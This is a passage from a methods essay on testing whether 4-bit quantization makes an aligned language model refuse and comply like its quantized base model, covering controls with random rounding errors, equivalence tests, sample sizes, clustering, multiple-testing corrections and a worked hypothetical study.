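A reader who knows that a model is quantized and expects it to behave like its base may take any rambling as confirmation. Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B could easily mislead such a reader. It failed to stop in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts and went on to invent the user's next message, as a base model might when it continues a transcript. The fault came from the rounded weights, because it persisted at 8.5% when Kaya ran them at 16 bits. But none of the model's other builds that Kaya checked had the fault, and this build's rate of harmful replies in the forced start hardly changed (−0.7 points). The build may have lost little more than its tendency to end its turn.

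Refusal wording can mislead too. Many models, including base models, use the same stock apology, so two models that refuse in the same words may otherwise behave very differently.

People still need to read replies to find faults that a judge has no label for. They can do this more fairly by choosing prompts at random, hiding the models' names, showing complete replies and collecting several for each prompt. Mixing in some pairs of replies from the original model and its 8-bit build would also help. If readers report as many important changes in those pairs as in the 4-bit ones, their impressions are not evidence of a 4-bit effect.

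### The missing comparison with the base

Kaya never tested the base models, so neither shift can show whether quantization brings an aligned model closer to its base. Llama's fall in compliance probably took it further away. Qwen2.5-3B's rise is consistent with a return, since a base model would probably continue a compliant opening readily, but a model whose refusals had weakened for some other reason would do the same.

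The matched errors suggest a control that would help. What follows is a proposal that nobody seems to have tried on refusal. If rounding pulls an aligned model toward its base, then Q(A) should move closer to Q(B) than random errors of the same size move A. A researcher would:

1. quantize A and B with the same method and settings, and measure the size of A's rounding errors
2. make random copies of A by shuffling those errors within each group of weights
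3. give A, Q(A), Q(B) and every random copy the same prompts, chosen without regard to how the quantized models behave
4. count the labels on which A, Q(A) and each random copy differ from Q(B)
5. check whether Q(A) has moved closer to Q(B) than nearly all the random copies have

Comparing with random copies matters because noise alone can close part of the gap. In the earlier example of 400 prompts, the aligned model's labels differed from Q(B)'s on 200 prompts, and undirected noise reduced that number to 180. A count of 178 for Q(A) would therefore mean very little, but a count of 140 would deserve attention.

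With six random copies, Q(A) would be closest one time in seven by chance. Using 19 copies lowers that to one in twenty. Running that many is practical for small models, since all of Kaya's logged runs together took about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory.

Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, however, so A and B receive almost the same rounding errors. If a weight is 0.230 in A and 0.229 in B, both round to 0.20, with errors of −0.030 and −0.029. Those shared errors might make both models refuse less, for example. Q(A) would then resemble Q(B) more than the random copies do, even if rounding had erased little of the fine-tuning. A second control would add the same random errors to both A and B. This preserves the difference between their weights, which rounding can remove.

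Here are two invented results for the same 400 prompts:

| Models compared | Labels that differ, first result | Labels that differ, second result |
|---|---|---|
| A and Q(B) | 200 | 200 |
| A with random errors, and Q(B) | 180 | 180 |
| Q(A) and Q(B) | 140 | 140 |
| A and B with the same random errors | 140 | 185 |

The first three rows are the same in both results and seem to show a return to the base. In the first result, giving both models the same random errors brings them as close together as rounding does, so shared damage is enough to explain the apparent return. In the second, shared random errors leave the models much further apart than rounding does, which would be good evidence that rounding removed part of what fine-tuning added, provided both quantized models still write coherent replies.

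*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* already includes some of the measurements needed for a matched comparison. It calculates how much of the weight difference between the fine-tuned model and the base survives quantization along its original direction, and checks how closely the two models' rounding errors align. It also tests random noise, but when it compares the two models' activations, it adds the noise only to the fine-tuned model. Adding the same noise to both would separate damage common to both models from a loss of the fine-tuning itself.

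## A worked design: how many prompts a claim of convergence needs

Suppose a team has an aligned model A with 8 billion parameters, its base model B and a 4-bit quantizer Q, and wants to know whether Q(A) behaves like Q(B). All the numbers in this example are hypothetical, but a real team would face the same choices.

### What to settle before the main run

The team tries everything out on 100 requests, then writes down its rules before collecting the main data:

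| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Quantizer | 4-bit round-to-nearest in blocks of 64, with the same settings for A and B |
| Outcomes | Refusal, harmful compliance, and resistance to misleading text |
| Material | 800 unrelated harmful requests and 800 facts, all new |
| Replies | One greedy reply per model and request, with the same program and chat template |
| Equivalence margin | 5 points either way, provided A and B are at least 25 points apart |
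| Ceiling on disagreement | Q(A) and Q(B) may differ on at most 25% of labels |
| Gap kept | A retained gap between 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Coherence | At least 90% of each quantized model's replies |

The team picks the requests without looking at how any of the four models answers them, and checks its judge against human labels for each model.

The margin must be small compared with the alignment gap. In the pilot, A refused about 50 points more often than B, so a build within the 5-point margin has kept at most a tenth of the gap. If A and B had been only 10 points apart, a build that kept half the gap could have counted as converged.

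The ceiling on disagreement depends on the noise floor, because even identical models don't always give identical answers. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (*When LLMs get significantly worse*, 2026) reran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 25,000 benchmark questions, changing only things that shouldn't matter, such as the type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Errors as large as those from 4-bit rounding cause more switches. In the pilot, two copies of B with different random errors of that size disagreed on 15% of labels, so it would be unreasonable to expect Q(A) and Q(B) to disagree on fewer.

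The team also needs to know that its method finds no difference when there is none. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checked this by drawing two samples of answers from each of 40 model set-ups and comparing them. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 set-ups, about as many as chance would produce.

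### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

In the pilot, Q(A) refused 30 of the 100 requests and Q(B) refused 22. There were 14 requests that only Q(A) refused and 6 that only Q(B) refused. A fair coin tossed 20 times would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17 points, so this result doesn't establish that the aligned model has gone back to its base. Q(A) could still refuse 15 points more often than Q(B), which would be almost a third of the original gap.

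Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, makes the same distinction. An NF4 build of Qwen2.5-7B counted as equivalent to its original because the 90% interval for the difference in quality fitted inside a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Kaplan had chosen that margin before the run. (The test measured general quality, so it doesn't show that the build refuses as often as its original.)

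Small samples can also mislead in the other direction. Kaya expected the 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B with the real rounding errors to shift about as much as the 4-bit build. On the first 150 prompts, the copy shifted by 0.7 points and the build by 4.7, so the prediction seemed to have failed. On all 562 prompts, the two shifts were 1.4 points apart.

Perfect agreement on a few prompts proves little. Two models that disagree on 14% of all requests will still agree on all 20 prompts in a sample about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so 20 matching labels can't rule out 14% disagreement. Ruling out 5% disagreement takes 59 matches in a row.

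### Testing for a difference and for equivalence

Let b be the number of requests that only Q(A) refuses, c the number that only Q(B) refuses, and N the total. Then

shift = (b − c) / N

flip rate = (b + c) / N

standard error = √((flip rate − shift²) / N)

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the shift. Kübler and colleagues derive it for an original model and its optimised version, and the same derivation applies equally well to Q(A) and Q(B).

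McNemar's test for a difference computes the chance that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b to c. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version because they only want to detect losses. A study of convergence needs the two-sided version because Q(A) could be above or below Q(B).

The flip rate can't replace this test. Kübler and colleagues compared two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. The first changed 8.7% of the scores and the second 9.0%, but only the second, which rounded the KV cache and the attention calculation, was significantly less accurate.

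An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least the margin, and asks whether the data rule this out. It consists of two one-sided tests. One has to rule out that Q(A) refuses at least 5 points more often than Q(B), and the other that it refuses at least 5 points less often. If each test uses the 5% standard, passing both is the same as having this 90% interval fit between −5 and 5:

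shift ± 1.645 × standard error

It is a 90% interval because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

Two models can pass both a difference test and an equivalence test, because with enough prompts a one-point difference can be statistically significant and still well inside the equivalence margin. They can also fail both tests, as in the pilot, in which case the result is inconclusive.

In Kaya's forced start, the judge's labels gave the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B a 90% interval from −3.0 to 3.0, so the build counted as equivalent to its original. The human labels covered far fewer replies and gave an interval from −9.1 to 10.7, which was too wide to confirm or contradict the equivalence.

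### How many prompts?

If the two models really do refuse equally often, the number of prompts needed to show it is about

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × flip rate / margin²

To detect a true difference of size d at a flip rate of f, the number is about

N = (1.960 × √f + 0.842 × √(f − d²))² / d²

The values 1.645 and 1.960 come from the 5% standard. The values 1.282 and 0.842 give each test an 80% chance of succeeding when it should, which statisticians call 80% power. These are the results:

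| Flip rate | Detect a 10-point difference | Detect a 5-point difference | Show equivalence within 5 points | Show equivalence within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 312 | 343 | 952 |
| 20% | 155 | 626 | 685 | 1,903 |
| 30% | 233 | 940 | 1,028 | 2,855 |

At the pilot's flip rate of 20%, showing that the models are within 5 points of each other takes about 685 prompts, more than four times as many as detecting a 10-point difference. The team shouldn't borrow the flip rate from another model, because 4-bit rounding changed from 0.8% to 28.1% of refusal labels in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. The team's own pilot gives only a rough estimate, since 20 flips in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 29%.

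The figure of 685 prompts is also based on a true difference of exactly zero. If Q(A)'s true refusal rate is one percentage point higher than Q(B)'s, 80% power requires about 800 prompts, and if it is two points higher, about 1,370. The team settles on 800.

Many safety tests are much smaller than this. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and calculated that this sample could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example where detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks include at least 1,000.

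To save effort, Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions on which a model's score never changes over ten randomly sampled answers. This cut one large benchmark almost in half and kept 86% of the flips that 4-bit quantization caused. Leaving out such questions would be a mistake in a study of convergence, because it would remove the requests that A always refuses and B always answers, which make up most of the alignment gap.

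### The results

These are the shares of the 800 replies with each label, and the share of the 800 facts on which each model still preferred the true answer after reading misleading text:

| | A | B | Q(A) | Q(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 40% | 39% | 38% |
| Harmful compliance | 3% | 42% | 34% | 40% |
| Harmless non-refusal | 6% | 15% | 23% | 16% |
| Incoherent | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
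| Still prefers the true answer | 71% | 66% | 67% | 65% |

Q(A) refused 84 requests that Q(B) did not, and Q(B) refused 76 that Q(A) did not. The shift in refusal rate is 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.58 and a 90% interval from −1.6 to 3.6. The interval fits inside the margin, so the two models refuse about equally often.

The two models also mostly refuse the same requests. They disagree on 20% of labels, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 22%, which is below the ceiling. If they refused at these rates but independently of each other, they would disagree on about 47%.

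Unlike the refusal rate, the rate of harmful compliance differs between the two models. Q(B) alone complied with 112 requests and Q(A) alone with 64, so Q(A) complied 6.0 points less often, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 8.7. If the two models were equally likely to comply, a split at least that uneven would have a chance of about 1 in 2,500 by McNemar's test. Q(A) now refuses as rarely as the quantized base, but when it doesn't refuse, its replies are more often harmless.

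The results for resistance to misleading text show how an equivalence test can go wrong. The quantized models differ by 2 points, and with flips on 18% of the facts, the 90% interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5, inside the margin. But A and B were only 5 points apart before quantization, so a build that had kept most of that gap might also have passed. This is why the team required a gap of at least 25 points. A suitable margin here would be one point, a fifth of the gap, and the test would then need about 15,000 facts.

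### An interval for the retained gap

The retained gap for refusal is 1/50, or 0.02. The team computes an interval for it by resampling the 800 requests, as Kaya did for a shift, keeping each request's labels from all four models together.

Each prompt's labels have to stay together because some requests are easy for every model to refuse, and drawing separately for each model would lose that information. The 90% interval for the refusal shift would then be 4.0 points either way instead of 2.6.

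| Outcome | A − B | Q(A) − Q(B), with 90% interval | Retained gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50 | 1.0 (−1.6 to 3.6) | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| Harmful compliance | −39 | −6.0 (−8.7 to −3.3) | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.24) |
| Still prefers the true answer | 5 | 2.0 (−0.5 to 4.5) | 0.40 (−0.2 to 1.5) |

The gap between A and B is so small in the last row that quantization might have kept the whole gap or removed it. If Q(A) and Q(B) refused equally often on 800 requests, with flips on 20%, the interval would widen roughly like this as the gap shrank:

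| Gap between A and B | 95% interval for the retained gap |
|---|---|
| 50 points | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| 20 points | −0.16 to 0.16 |
| 10 points | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| 5 points | −0.79 to 0.79 |

Below about 3 points, the gap between A and B might itself be zero, and the ratio is then meaningless.

### Related prompts and repeated replies

All of these calculations treat the 800 requests as unrelated. Suppose the team had instead written 160 requests and reworded each one five ways. If a model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the others, so 800 labels contain less information than they seem to. When groups have m prompts and the differences within a group have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of

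1 + (m − 1) × r

With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and 800 prompts give about as much information as 267 independent ones. The interval for the refusal shift would run from −3.5 to 5.5, and the team could no longer claim equivalence from the same labels.

The remedy is to treat the group as the unit. Miller gives formulas for this and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on one reading test where many questions share a passage. Kaplan used six paraphrases of most questions and calculated intervals by drawing whole questions at random, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

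Several replies per prompt help if the models sample at random. Miller splits the variance of the difference into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from sampling, and only the second shrinks with more replies. Suppose the total variance per prompt is 0.20, of which 0.08 comes from the prompts and 0.12 from sampling. With five replies from each model, it falls to

0.08 + 0.12/5 = 0.104

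and the number of prompts needed for the 5-point margin falls from 685 to about 356. That takes 1,780 replies per model, so it only makes sense when good prompts are scarcer than computing time. Even with unlimited replies, the team would need about 274 prompts. Each prompt now has a refusal rate instead of a single label, so McNemar's test no longer applies, and the team would calculate its intervals from the differences between those rates.

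Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. In one of his examples, it also triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions, which repeated sampling can't reduce.

### Many builds and many outcomes

If the team tested four builds on three outcomes, it would run twelve tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false result is 46%.

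Holm's method corrects for this. It sorts the p-values (the chances of a result at least this extreme if the assumption under test were true) from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. The equivalence test for refusal has a p-value of about 0.0057, which is convincing if the team named this build and outcome beforehand as its main test, but not if it is the best of twelve results. To keep 80% power at the stricter threshold, the team would need about 1,230 prompts instead of 685.

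The correction has to cover every test the team ran, including those it doesn't report. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, runs all the pairwise comparisons and corrects across all of them. It offers Holm's method and the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

A claim that a build has converged on refusal, harmful compliance and honesty together needs no correction for multiple testing. All three equivalence tests have to succeed, so extra tests don't raise the team's chance of succeeding by luck.

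### Comparing whole replies

Labels ignore most of what a model writes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole replies instead, to find out whether an online service is really running the model it advertises. They collect several replies to each prompt from both models and measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

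distance = similarity within the first model + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them

where each similarity is an average over pairs of replies to the same prompt. If the averages are 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22, the distance is 0.12. To see whether chance could produce that, one can shuffle the replies between the two models many times and recalculate the distance each time.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running Llama models and found that replies from 11 of them didn't match the weights Meta had released.

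A significant result would show that Q(A) and Q(B) write differently, but the difference might be only in tone or length. The test could detect fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 samples, so it would probably distinguish Q(A) from Q(B) even if they refused exactly the same requests.

A non-significant result can't show convergence either. The sample may be too small, or the models may differ in a way that the similarity measure can't detect. Suppose one model answers "I can" or "We can't", and the other "I can't" or "We can", each half the time. They never give the same reply, but both use the same words equally often at each position, so the measured distance between them is zero.

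*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) proposes tests that avoid the sample-size problem. Like the equivalence test for refusal rates, they start from the assumption that two distributions differ by at least a chosen margin. Choosing the margin would be the hard part, because nobody knows what distance between replies corresponds to a 5-point difference in refusals.

The distance is still useful alongside the labels. In a coding test, Gao and colleagues found two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that both scored below 10%, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. Two models that match on refusals could differ in the same way.

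### From numbers to a verdict

The team reaches a separate verdict for each outcome, using the thresholds it chose at the start:

| Verdict | What the intervals have to show | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap kept | Retained gap between 0.8 and 1.2 | Both quantized models are coherent |
| Partly lost | Whole interval for the retained gap between 0 and 0.8, and interval for Q(A) − Q(B) not entirely inside the margin | Both are coherent |
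| Converged | Q(A) − Q(B) within the margin, and A − B at least five times the margin | Both are coherent, disagreement is below the ceiling, and Q(B) is still close to B |
| Collapsed | Any result | Fewer than 90% of replies are coherent in either quantized model, and a second program gives the same result |
| Moved elsewhere | Retained gap below 0 or above 1.2 and Q(A) − Q(B) not within the margin, or equal rates with disagreement above the ceiling or far from B's rate | Both are coherent, and Q(A) clearly differs from A |
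| Undecided | None of the other rows fits, or A − B is too small | More prompts, or prompts with a larger gap |

Refusal has converged, and resistance to misleading text is undecided. The gap in harmful compliance is partly lost, because the retained gap is between 0.07 and 0.24 and the quantized models could differ by as much as 8.7 points. The team can say that its 4-bit build refuses harmful requests much as the quantized base model does, but not that it behaves like the base model in general. To say that rounding erased the fine-tuning, the team would also need the controls with random errors.

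The second program matters when a model appears to have collapsed, because the software may be at fault. Kübler and colleagues saw a 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B fall from 57.2% to 17.7% on their benchmarks in vLLM. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same build in another program, and they suspect a bug in vLLM.

A verdict also holds only for the settings the team tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. When it reasoned first, the model gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest only 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, but the gap was 30.4 points with reasoning switched off. A team with a reasoning model should therefore test it with and without reasoning.

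The write-up should include:

- the rates for all four models on every outcome, with the number of prompts and of unrelated groups
- the flips in each direction between Q(A) and Q(B), and the noise floor
- the margin and the other thresholds, and when the team chose them
- the intervals for the difference and for the retained gap
- every build and outcome tested, including those that showed nothing
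- the quantizer's settings, the program, the prompt format, and the sampling and reasoning settings
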